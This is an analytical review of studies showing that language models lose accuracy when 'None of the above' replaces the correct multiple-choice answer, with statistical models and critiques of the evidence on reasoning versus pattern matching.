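The paper's text also assigns the drops of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to the wrong models. The table is more trustworthy, since each drop in it equals the difference between the two counts. The text also says DeepSeek-R1 got six questions wrong, but six is the net number of correct answers it lost. Scimex's press summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, repeats that DeepSeek got six of the 68 wrong, when it got 11 wrong.

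The confidence intervals are wide, as expected with only 68 questions. They also seem to come from a different set of questions, because every bound is a multiple of 1/74, not 1/68 (2.7% is 2/74 and 18.9% is 14/74). This probably doesn't change the overall result, but it makes the exact limits unreliable.

Bedi and colleagues report that even DeepSeek-R1's drop is statistically significant. With a net loss of six answers, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of 3.1% if the model lost six and gained none, but 7.0% if it lost seven and gained one. One question going the other way would therefore have put the result above the usual 5% limit. The four non-reasoning models' drops are much too large for one question to change their significance. DeepSeek-R1's interval doesn't overlap with those of Gemini, GPT-4o or Llama, so its advantage over them is fairly secure. o3-mini's interval overlaps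 with those of all four non-reasoning models.

### Would a model that reasons keep its score?

Bedi and colleagues argue that if models truly reason, their performance should stay the same, "because the underlying clinical reasoning remains unchanged". A drop would suggest that they are matching patterns instead.

This would be true of a perfect reasoner. It isn't true of one that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a model has never seen the exam and judges each of four options from its medical knowledge. It always recognises the correct answer and prefers it to any other, so it scores 100% on the original questions. But it also has a small probability, e, of finding any given distractor good enough to choose when nothing better is available. If these errors are independent, it chooses the none option only when it rejects all three distractors:

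score after replacement = (1 − e)³

The score falls to 86% when e = 5%, to 73% when e = 10% and to 51% when e = 20%. The model uses the same knowledge and reasoning in both versions. Its uncertainty about the other options didn't show in the original questions because it could choose the correct answer.

DeepSeek-R1 kept about 90% of its correct answers and Llama-3.3-70B about 53%. Error rates of roughly 3% and 19% per distractor would produce those figures. The drops in the table could therefore occur without pattern matching, though this calculation doesn't show how the models actually worked.

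There is some support for the idea that each additional distractor gives a model another chance to make a mistake. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions with one to three distractors, or up to four on MedQA. On cases from the medical journal JAMA, the rate at which models correctly chose "None of the Above" fell nearly twice as fast as ordinary accuracy with each extra distractor. For GPT-5.2, it fell three to four times as fast.

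Guo and colleagues also dispute that pattern matching explains the whole drop. They tested three versions of the questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". With three distractors on the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement about 50%, 25% and 20% of the time, respectively. The familiar answer was missing from all three versions, so its absence can't explain the difference between them.

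The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. If a model has ruled out every option, "None of the Above" is the natural reply, and "I don't know" would be odd. The JAMA questions are also about what the doctor should do next, which often has a defensible second-best answer. Guo and colleagues don't report that clinicians checked the altered questions. Still, the result shows that the wording of the replacement affects how often a model chooses it.

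The two main studies have different limits as tests of memory and reasoning. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check their questions and let the models write out their reasoning, but they used only public questions, so they cannot tell whether a model remembered the exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues included private and translated questions, which let them look for memory. But they filtered questions with a script, and they asked for only a letter as the answer, which gave most of the models little chance to reason.

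Three models took part in both studies, and their relative drops are inconsistent:

| Model | English MMLU, letter only (%) | MedQA, written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.0 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 43.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.5 | 30.0 |

Claude looks much more dependent on familiar answers than GPT-4o on MMLU, but less dependent on MedQA. The subjects, the prompts and possibly the model versions differ between the two tests, so the table doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. The reversal still counts against treating a replacement drop as a fixed property of a model, such as the share of its answers that come from memory.

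### Newer models on medical questions

*LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a news report in The Decoder, noted that Bedi and colleagues had not tested the latest reasoning models of the time. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four later models on other MedQA questions and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

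Afrasyab deleted the correct answer and added "None of the other answers is correct" at the end of the list. In this version only, the prompt also told the models that one option said the answer was missing or the information was insufficient, and to choose that option if it was the most appropriate. The table shows accuracy before and after replacement.

| Model | MedQA, 300 questions (%) | MedMCQA, 200 questions (%) |
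|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3 → 84.3 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 → 85.7 | 90.0 → 59.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0 → 90.7 | 86.5 → 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3 → 92.3 | 87.5 → 75.0 |

The drops on MedQA, 1 to 11 points, are mostly smaller than those Bedi and colleagues found, though DeepSeek-R1's drop in their study was also within this range. The hint in the prompt may partly explain the difference. On MedMCQA the drops are still large, from 12.5 to 30.5 points. Its questions are short and mostly test factual knowledge, so they give a model fewer clinical details for ruling out a distractor. Afrasyab doesn't report whether a clinician checked the altered questions, and some may have had a reasonable second-best answer.

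Afrasyab's repeated runs also show how much the failure rate depends on the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to choose the none option on 15.7% of the 300 MedQA questions. On a fixed set of 50, it failed on an average of 26.8% over five runs, which differed by no more than two points. A result from 68 questions could therefore easily be several points higher or lower with a different 68, even if repeated runs on the same questions gave nearly the same result.

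A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, still has trouble when the correct answer is "None of the above". *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports the model's results on MetaMedQA, a medical set that includes some questions with that answer and others with no answer at all. With medium reasoning effort and no warning about such questions, the model got 94.6% right when the correct answer was listed and 73.9% right when it was "None of the above". The two figures come from different questions, so the gap of about 21 points does not measure how much accuracy drops when the correct answer is replaced.

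Apart from the small drops for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on MedQA, these gaps are much larger than the losses of under 2.5 points that Liu and colleagues found in logical reasoning. One likely reason is that a deductive question includes the information needed to reject each distractor. In medicine, that information has to come from the model itself, which may have learned a lot about the right treatment but too little about the other three options to rule them out.

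## What besides a shortcut can make the score fall?

Accuracy can fall after a replacement even when the new questions are valid and the model used no shortcut on the originals. Ruling out every option may take stronger evidence than finding the best one. A model may also avoid options like "none of the above", follow an instruction to pick something, or reason correctly and then choose the wrong letter.

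### Rejecting every option takes better evidence

The earlier calculation for medical questions assumed that a model always recognises the correct answer when it is listed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence, allows a more realistic version. Suppose a solver reads each option and forms an impression of how strongly the passage supports it. These impressions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 2 for the correct answer and 0 for each distractor.

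On the original question, the solver picks the strongest of the four options. Its chance of being right is:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − 2) Φ(x)³ dx ≈ 82.3%

Here φ(x − 2) is the probability density of the correct answer's strength at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor is weaker than x.

Once a none option replaces the correct answer, picking the strongest impression no longer works, because one of the distractors will always be the strongest. The solver needs a threshold, and it chooses the none option only if all three distractors fall below it. With a threshold of 1, halfway between the two means, its chance of being right is:

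P(none) = Φ(1)³ = 0.841³ ≈ 59.6%

The drop is almost 23 points, although the solver has memorised nothing and judges the options exactly as before.

The size of the drop depends on the threshold. The next table also includes the control condition, in which the none option replaces a distractor. In that condition, the solver picks the strongest listed option if it exceeds the threshold, and the none option otherwise.

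| Threshold | None option replaces the key (%) | None option replaces a distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 86.2 |
| 1 | 59.6 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 49.4 |

A solver with a threshold of 0 gets 82.3% of the original questions right and only 12.5% of the replaced ones. GPT-4's scores on ReClor are similar, at 87.4% and 14.5%. A solver that accepts an option on weak evidence will nearly always accept one of the three distractors, so it can score below chance even if it understands the passage fairly well.

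The score drops less when the evidence is clearer. If the correct answer's mean strength is 4 and the threshold is 2, the solver scores about 99% on the originals and 93% on the replaced questions. Clearer evidence could be one reason Liu and colleagues found such small drops in 2026.

*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* also concludes that questions with a none option are harder than questions with the same content and no such option. It analyses idealised tests, and the result holds whether the scoring rule encourages or discourages guessing.

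### Can models reject distractors one at a time?

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* provides data for checking this explanation. The study took knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. It turned each option into a separate true-or-false question in one test and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in another.

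The table shows the results on MMLU without solved examples. The middle column, calculated for this report, is the cube of the rejection rate. It estimates how often the model would reject all three distractors if its mistakes were independent.

| Model | Distractors rejected one at a time (%) | All three rejected, if independent (%) | None option chosen when correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 38.9 | 60.3 |
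| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9 | 28.6 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5 | 32.1 | 23.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 58.8 | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 52.5 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 43.7 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 41.7 | 7.3 | 22.6 |

Six of the seven models chose the "none" option more often than the estimate predicts. Their mistakes about individual distractors are enough to explain their low scores, without any bias against "none" options. GPT-3.5 did worse than predicted, so it may have had an additional problem.

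The estimate is rough. A model's mistakes probably cluster on hard questions, so it would be more likely to reject all three distractors on easier ones. A tendency to answer "true" would also make the rejection rates too low.

The study also reports that when models accepted a distractor, their confidence was 84% to 99% as high as when they accepted the right answer. This comparison leaves out the distractors that models rejected, so it doesn't show how well they can tell right options from wrong ones.

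A shortcut can also make a model poor at rejecting wrong options. A model that answered the original questions by recognising a memorised phrase would struggle to say what is wrong with the other options. These results explain how the score can fall after a replacement, but not how the model found the original answers.

### Students lose marks too

Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%, a relative drop of 32%, when the none option was the correct answer. The 28 language models in Tam and colleagues' own experiment lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but they took a different test, so the two figures don't show that models are worse at this than people.

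In *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, Klapproth compared three versions of a test taken by 128 students. "None of the above" was the correct answer in one version, a distractor in another and absent from the third. The option made the test harder but had no significant effect on its reliability or on how well its questions separated strong students from weak ones.

Students' scores can fall too, so a drop doesn't have to come from something peculiar to language models. But students also recognise answers. Someone who half remembers a phrase from a textbook may pick it out of a list but not know what to choose when it is missing. The human results therefore can't rule out recognition as a cause of a model's drop.

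Many language models pass over "none of the above" when it is right. People seem to make the opposite mistake. According to *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses*, earlier studies found that examinees chose this option comparatively often when it was wrong.

### Reluctance to choose a none option

Tam and colleagues tested models with up to 671 billion parameters on MMLU and asked them to reason step by step before answering. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% on the original questions to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. They describe the loss when "None of the above" was correct as a consistent 30% to 50%, but individual models lost from 16 to almost 60 points.

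The loss in the control condition was small, at 6.4 points, but it suggests that most of the models sometimes chose the none option wrongly. A model that never chose it should have scored slightly higher in this condition, yet all 28 scored lower.

Losses when the none option was the correct answer were smallest in mathematics, at 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics, compared with 66% in business ethics. (The abstract gives lower figures, 14.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for business ethics.) As with o3-mini's mathematics results, a model that can calculate the answer doesn't need it to be listed. Business ethics questions often require comparing the options, which is harder when the best one is missing.

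The wording mattered too. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases for the correct none option on three models.

| Text of the none option | Llama 8B (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4 | 22.4 | 37.6 |
| No valid options | 21.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6 | 35.8 | 49.4 |
| None of the above | 32.3 | 31.7 | 47.6 |

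Llama's score with the best phrase was more than double its score with the worst, although the questions and distractors were the same. A shortcut on the original questions can't explain this difference, because all four phrases replace the original answer.

### Training a model to choose it

Tam and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence that a model's willingness to choose the none option affects the drop. They took training questions from MMLU and made versions in which the none option was the correct answer and versions in which it was a wrong one. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answered each version eight times, and they kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. They then trained the model either with supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate a correct answer, or with direct preference optimisation, which taught it to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect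 one. For comparison, they trained another copy only on questions without none options.

| Test questions | No none options in training (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Preference training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| None option as key | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| None option as distractor | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |

Preference training cut the drop in accuracy after answer replacement from 34.7 points to 5.9 but barely changed accuracy on the original questions. The training probably made the model choose the none option more readily. It is much less likely that the drop measured how many original answers came from recognition, because the training would then have had to replace most of that recognition with reasoning while barely changing the original score.

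The control condition supports this interpretation, because the trained model lost 9.4 points when the none option was a distractor. A changed threshold would have the same kind of effect. In the signal-detection example, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 raises the score by 47 points when the none option is correct and lowers it by 7 when it is wrong.

The change carried over to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the training didn't include. Accuracy rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when the none option was the correct answer, but fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was an incorrect one.

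A few solved examples can also affect how often a model chooses the none option, as Kawabata and Sugawara's results for InstructGPT suggested. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, examples with "None of the above" as the answer raised GPT-3.5's score on the replaced MMLU questions from 23.7% to 48.5% but lowered LLaMA 2 13B's from 17.2% to 6.7%, so such examples don't reliably raise scores.

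### Avoiding "none" or preferring a distractor

A model may fail to choose a none option because it favors another option on the list. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct "None of the Above" only 3.2% of the time on one dataset. It chose a popular named entity, such as a well-known person or place, 67.5% of the time.

A distractor can also be nearly right. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems such as allocating houses to people with different preferences. When no listed solution met the required standard, models tended to choose one that met a weaker version of it. For example, they chose an allocation in the "weak core" when the task required the "strict core". An allocation is in the weak core if no group can trade among themselves so that every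 member gains. The strict core also requires that no group can trade among themselves so that some members gain and none lose. The standard is exact, so the weaker solution is wrong, but it is still the closest option on the list.

The clearest evidence for attraction comes from varying the distractors. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from its lists and added "none of the above". When the other choices were drawn at random from the same dataset, models selected "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of the lists. With the question's own distractors, they selected it in 79% to 88% of the lists from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, but in only 7% to 37% of the lists based on European Court of Human Rights cases.

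A fixed threshold can produce results that range from 7% to 100%, but a fixed dislike of none options can't. In the signal-detection example with a threshold of 1, the solver chooses the none option 99.6% of the time if the distractors' mean strength is −2, and 12.5% of the time if it is 1. ReClor's exam writers worked to make their distractors plausible, so we should expect low scores on the replaced questions from any solver whose evidence isn't very good.

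Plausibility may not fully explain the fall in every kind of model. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. The models were almost as confident in their choice after the correct answer was removed as before, and they usually gave the "none" option a probability near zero.

### Obeying an instruction to pick an option

When no option is correct and the list has no "none of the above" option, a model may choose a wrong answer because the prompt tells it to choose. Góral and colleagues tested this most directly by replacing the options for simple addition problems with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked one every time, probably because of the instruction, since a noun is not a plausible sum. Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always objected.

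The researchers suspected that training models to be helpful had made them too obedient. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further on instructions or human preferences. On addition problems with two wrong options and no hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded 99% of the time and the preference-trained version 16%. But DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% as a base model, 12% after instruction training and 100% after further preference training, so such training doesn't always make a model more obedient.

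The base models' high scores may also be inflated, because a model still got credit if it gave the right sum instead of answering only A or B as instructed.

Góral and colleagues gave a similar task to 50 people, who answered 27 ordinary questions and 3 trick questions with no correct option. Participants averaged 26.5 correct answers on the ordinary questions and 2.02 on the trick questions, and 14 people missed all three trick questions. Góral and colleagues conclude that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions, but their figures contradict this. An average of 2.02 means 101 correct answers in total. If 14 people had none, the other 36 missed only 7 between them, so at most 21 of the 50 people, or 42%, missed any.

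Obedience to an instruction to name a letter is a poor explanation for the drops on ReClor, because a model could obey by choosing the none option on the list. Obedience matters much more for tests that alter or delete the correct answer without offering a none option.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed this conflict by telling models to answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. They took 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and deleted the correct option from each, leaving nine. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The last column covers only questions whose original version the model had answered correctly in all three runs.

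| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Abstained after deletion (%) | Abstained on reliably solved questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 47.8 | 54.5 |

GPT-5 chose a wrong option about 10% of the time, even on questions it had solved three times. It was running at low reasoning effort, which may have raised the error rate. With nine distractors, a 1.2% chance of accepting each one would be enough to produce a 10% error rate.

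The wording of the instruction had a large effect. When Kim and Jung told models only how answers would be scored, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. When they explicitly told it to abstain if no choice was correct, this fell to 9.1%. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer made little difference. Under the main scoring rule (+4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever an option has more than a 20% chance of being right. A model given only the scoring rule could therefore reasonably choose an option if it was uncertain about its calculation.

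Kim and Jung also excluded 119 of their original 1,237 questions as invalid, 47 for errors in the answer key and 72 because another remaining option could be correct. In one of the 72, the ratio 15:60 was still among the options after they had deleted the equivalent 1:4. Without these exclusions, GPT-5's abstention rate would have been 82.5% instead of 88.4%. Invalid questions can noticeably lower the score even in mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to check.

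### Right reasoning, wrong selection

A model can also work out the correct answer, fail to find it in the list and choose a wrong option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) graded models' written reasoning separately from their final choice. They used 300 school mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was "Something else". In one version the correct answer was among the other four options, and in another "Something else" was correct.

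| Model | Right choice, answer listed (%) | Right choice, "Something else" correct (%) | Right reasoning, answer listed (%) | Right reasoning, "Something else" correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 16.7 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.3 | 19.0 | 81.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 67.3 | 2.0 | 60.7 | 54.0 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 67 points, nearly as much as GPT-4's did on ReClor, while the share of problems on which it reasoned correctly stayed at about 80%. On these problems, a large drop didn't mean that the model couldn't reason.

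Song and colleagues found that models often chose the listed number closest to their own result. Some models recalculated repeatedly, trying to reach a listed number. Changing the option "Something else" to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score from 16.7% to 32.3%, so the unusual phrase was part of the problem.

Each grader scored a separate share of the outputs, so there is no measure of how well the graders agreed. But the gap between 80% and 17% is far too large for ordinary disagreement to explain.

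The results differed on a second set of 300 problems, which required short deductions from three relevant facts. When "Something else" was correct, GPT-3.5 chose it on 10.7% of them. It reasoned correctly on 37.7%, down from 60.7% when the answer was listed. Removing the answer seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning as well as its choice.

GPT-4o had the opposite mismatch on these deductions. It chose "Something else" correctly 83.7% of the time, but graders accepted its reasoning on only 41.8% of the problems. The graders were strict and required every step to be correct, but the gap still suggests that a model can choose a none option without having worked out the answer. The final choice can therefore make a model's logical reasoning look worse or better than it is.

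### Evidence that models use the none option selectively

If a model chose or avoided the none option regardless of the question, its choices would carry no information about whether the answer was missing. Raman and colleagues checked for this by treating the choice as a detection task. DeepSeek R1 70B had a recall of 0.58, meaning it chose the none option on 58% of the questions where that option was correct. Its precision was 0.85, meaning 85% of its none answers were correct.

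The model chose the none option 58% of the time when it was correct and 6% of the time when another option was correct. This rules out the possibility that the model avoided or favored the none option regardless of the question, but it still missed 42% of the cases in which the answer was absent.

Raman and colleagues report that most reasoning models followed this pattern, but some did much worse. QwQ-32B had a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.36. It chose the none option about as often when that option was wrong (37%) as when it was right (36%), so its choices hardly depended on whether the correct answer was listed.

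In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a benchmark about people's thoughts and feelings. A model receives a description of a speaker's mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, and chooses which of four continuations of a conversation fits it. To make the none option correct, the researchers rewrote the description to contradict the original and left the continuations unchanged. To look for false alarms, they kept the original description and added the none option.

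The table shows the range across three kinds of conversation, with 100 questions of each kind.

| Model | Chose the none option when correct (%) | Chose it when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 to 87 | 0 to 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 to 76 | 0 |
| Mistral 24B | 81 to 98 | 0 to 1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 73 to 86 | 4 to 11 |

The models clearly responded to the change in the description, but they may not have needed much reasoning to do so. On the original task, Mistral 24B found the correct continuation less than 8% of the time, well below chance, because the distractors closely resembled it. The rewritten descriptions were meant to be obviously false, so perhaps no continuation looked like a good match. A model could then choose the "none" option by noticing the poor match, much as models did with the random choices in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*. Replacing the key in a ReClor question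 leaves the passage and its plausible distractors in place, so the remaining choices are harder to reject.

### What the distractor-replacement control rules out

The table shows what several explanations predict for a model that does well on the original questions, both in the replacement test and in the control.

| Explanation | None option replaces the key | None option replaces a distractor |
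|---|---|---|
| The phrase confuses the model wherever it appears | large drop | large drop |
| The model always chooses the none option | 100% | 0% |
| The model never chooses the none option | 0% | same score or slightly higher |
| Rejecting every option is harder | drop | small drop |
| The model reasons correctly but picks the nearest listed answer | large drop | little change |
| The model recognised the original answer | drop | little change |

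Tam and colleagues' averages of 35.0% and 67.4% don't fit either of the first two rows. Complete avoidance, in the third row, also fits poorly because accuracy fell slightly in the control, but a milder reluctance remains possible.

The control can't separate the last three explanations. In the signal-detection example, the solver uses no shortcut, yet it scores 59.6% when the none option is the key and 79.0% when it is a distractor. On the mathematics problems of Song and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 16.7% and 83.7% in the same two conditions, though its reasoning was right about equally often in both.

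## If a model keeps its score, does that show it reasons?

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues gave twelve models 6,235 logical reasoning questions from exams such as the LSAT, the GMAT and the Chinese civil service exam. They then replaced every correct answer with "None of the Above". The models scored between 78.5% and 83.0% on the original questions. The largest drop after the replacement was 1.85 percentage points, and two models scored slightly higher. This table shows six of the models.

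| Model | Original (%) | Replaced (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 83.0 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 82.0 | 80.2 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 82.1 | +0.7 |
| o3 | 81.0 | 80.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1 | 78.5 | −0.6 |

GPT-4 lost 73 points on ReClor in 2023, so the results have clearly changed since then. But the two studies used different questions, and Liu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the models.

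### Why the scores may have held

The questions seem to be the same collection that *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* describes, since that paper has the same first author, the same number of questions and nearly the same list of exams. In that collection, 3,766 questions have three options and only 1,575 have four. More than half of the questions (3,402) are textual entailment, where the task is typically to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

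Replacing the correct answer is a much milder change in questions like these. Suppose the conclusion is that anyone who can write essays on a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills, and the none option replaces "true". A model that derives the conclusion from the context can rule out both "false" and "uncertain" from that alone, whereas in ReClor it would need a separate argument against each distractor.

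The paper classes 1,354 questions as argument analysis, and these are the most like ReClor's. GLM-5's score dropped by 1.85 points, a net loss of about 115 questions. Even if all 115 were argument analysis questions, its accuracy on those would have fallen by only about 8.5 points, unless gains on other kinds of question offset a larger loss. This is fairly good evidence that the huge drops of 2023 no longer occur in models like GLM-5 on questions like ReClor's.

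Although Liu and colleagues report no check that "None of the Above" was correct in the questions they altered, the drops are also too small to include many errors on ambiguous questions. If models had chosen a defensible second-best answer in a tenth of the argument analysis questions, that alone would have lowered their overall scores by about two points.

The exact changes in score also deserve little weight. Claude Opus 4.6's original score, 79.06%, matches the earlier paper's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. If Liu and colleagues reused that figure, the Claude row compares scores from two different models. Ten of the other eleven original scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which would be very unlikely for exact scores on 6,235 questions. They may be rounded or come from a smaller sample.

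### How a score can hold without reasoning

A model that always chooses the none option scores 100% on fully replaced questions, and a model with a weaker preference for that option can keep a steady score.

Let r be the share of questions that a model answers by reasoning, correctly in both versions. On the rest, let g be the probability that it gets the original right in some other way, such as recognising the answer, and let u be the probability that it chooses the none option after the replacement. Then:

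original score = r + (1 − r) × g
replaced score = r + (1 − r) × u
replacement drop = (1 − r) × (g − u)

If g and u are equal, the drop is zero whatever the value of r. The models in this table are hypothetical.

| Answered by reasoning (r) | Other originals right (g) | None option chosen on the others (u) | Original score | Replaced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
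| 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The first two models have identical scores, although one reasons on four times as many questions as the other. The third never reasons, yet its score rises. It could be a model that recognises most of the original answers and picks the none option when it doesn't recognise any of the other options.

There is no evidence that the models in the 2026 study behaved like this, but the results can't rule it out because Liu and colleagues report no control in which the none option replaced a distractor. Newer models may also have seen more none options in training, since Bao and colleagues released their altered datasets in 2023.

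### Training a model on replaced questions

An experiment by Bao and colleagues shows how much the two scores can differ. They trained Alpaca-7B separately on ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQAv2. Keeping the size of each training set constant, they altered between 0% and 50% of the questions by replacing the correct answer and shuffling the options. The table compares the results at 0% and 50%.

| Dataset and share of training questions altered | Original (%) | Shuffled (%) | Replaced (%) | Replaced and shuffled (%) |
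|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, none | 11.1 | 34.9 | 28.4 | 22.7 |
| LogiQA, half | 4.3 | 5.4 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| LogiQAv2, none | 19.1 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| LogiQAv2, half | 35.4 | 21.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| ReClor, none | 16.8 | 52.8 | 23.6 | 27.2 |
| ReClor, half | 15.4 | 14.0 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

On LogiQA, the model trained on half-altered data got 67% of the replaced questions right but only 4% of the originals. Reasoning can't explain both scores, because each original question has the same three distractors as its replaced version. If the model had rejected all three by reasoning in two-thirds of the replaced questions, it could have rejected them in the originals too, leaving only the correct answer. It had evidently learned to choose the none option, and without that option it scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing.

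Bao and colleagues take a more favourable view of LogiQAv2, which has more than 10,000 training questions. They report that altering half of them improved performance on all four versions of the test, and they recommend larger training sets with a higher share of altered questions. They acknowledge that the smaller datasets showed no such benefit.

The score on the original LogiQAv2 questions rose from 19.1% to 35.4%, but the score on the shuffled questions fell slightly, from 21.2% to 21.0%, so the improvement didn't extend to all four versions. The model also reached 35.4% on the originals when only 15% of its training questions were altered. It scored 79% on questions with both changes but only 21%, which is below chance, on questions with shuffled options alone. By the same argument as for LogiQA, a model that had learned to reject the distractors would have done well on both kinds of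 question.

The preference training by Tam and colleagues had a similar but milder effect. It removed most of the drop in score that occurred when answers were replaced, and hardly changed the original score.

### Adding equivalent sentences to the prompt

Bao and colleagues also raised GPT-4's score without training it. On ReClor questions with both changes, its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 87.7%, about the same as on the originals. It rose from about 17% to 55.1% on LogiQA and from about 17% to 70.3% on LogiQAv2. GPT-3.5 improved less, from 18.5% to 36.7% on ReClor.

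To do this, they added logically equivalent sentences to the prompts using a program called AMR-LDA. Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*. The program turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph according to a law of logic and turns it back into a sentence. It uses contraposition and three other laws:

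- Implication changes "if P then Q" into "not P or Q", or the reverse.
- Commutation swaps the two halves of an "and" sentence.
- Double negation changes "the eagle is strong" into "the eagle is not weak".

In the prompts, Bao and colleagues followed each option with an equivalent sentence and, when the program could produce them, equivalents of the context. They conclude that these additions gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 useful extra detail. In the keyboarding question, for example, the program can make explicit that anyone who can use a computer has keyboarding skills, which saves the model a step.

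There is another possible explanation. AMR-LDA seems to have nothing to add to "none of the other options is correct". That sentence has no "if", "and" or "or", so contraposition, implication and commutation don't apply, and the program skips double negation for sentences that are already negative, including those with "none". The replaced keyboarding question would then look like this:

| Option | Sentence added to it | Context added to it |
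|---|---|---|
| A. Anyone who cannot write essays on a word processor has no keyboarding skills. | Anyone with keyboarding skills can write essays on a word processor. | yes |
| B. None of the other options is correct. | nothing | no |
| C. Anyone who cannot write essays on a word processor cannot use a computer. | Anyone who can use a computer can write essays on a word processor. | yes |
| D. Anyone with some keyboarding skills can write essays on a word processor. | Anyone who cannot write essays on a word processor has no keyboarding skills. | yes |

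The correct answer is the only one without additions, so GPT-4 may have picked it because it stood out. Bao and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis, but it would help explain why the gain was so large. Equivalent sentences add no information, and most ReClor questions ask what strengthens, weakens or explains something, so rewriting "if" sentences shouldn't help much with them. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning had raised its score on the same set to only 18.2%.

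Two facts count against the hypothesis. An ordinary option with "not" but no "if", "and" or "or" would also have no additions, so the none option wouldn't always stand out. GPT-3.5 had the same clue and still scored only 36.7%. Adding neutral text to the none option would show whether the clue mattered.

### Turning the options into compound statements

Liu and colleagues consider replacement too easy for current models because the task is still to find one correct option. Their method, LogiHard, turns the original four options into statements I to IV and uses new options about which of these statements are true. The model must select every correct option, and there may be several.

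The method could turn options A to D of the keyboarding question into statements I to IV. LogiHard counts statement II, the original correct answer, as true and the others as false.

| New option | Scored as |
|---|---|
| A. Only II is true. | correct |
| B. I or III is true. | wrong |
| C. II or IV is true. | correct |
| D. IV is not true. | correct |
| E. Neither I nor III is true. | correct |
| F. None of the statements is true. | wrong |

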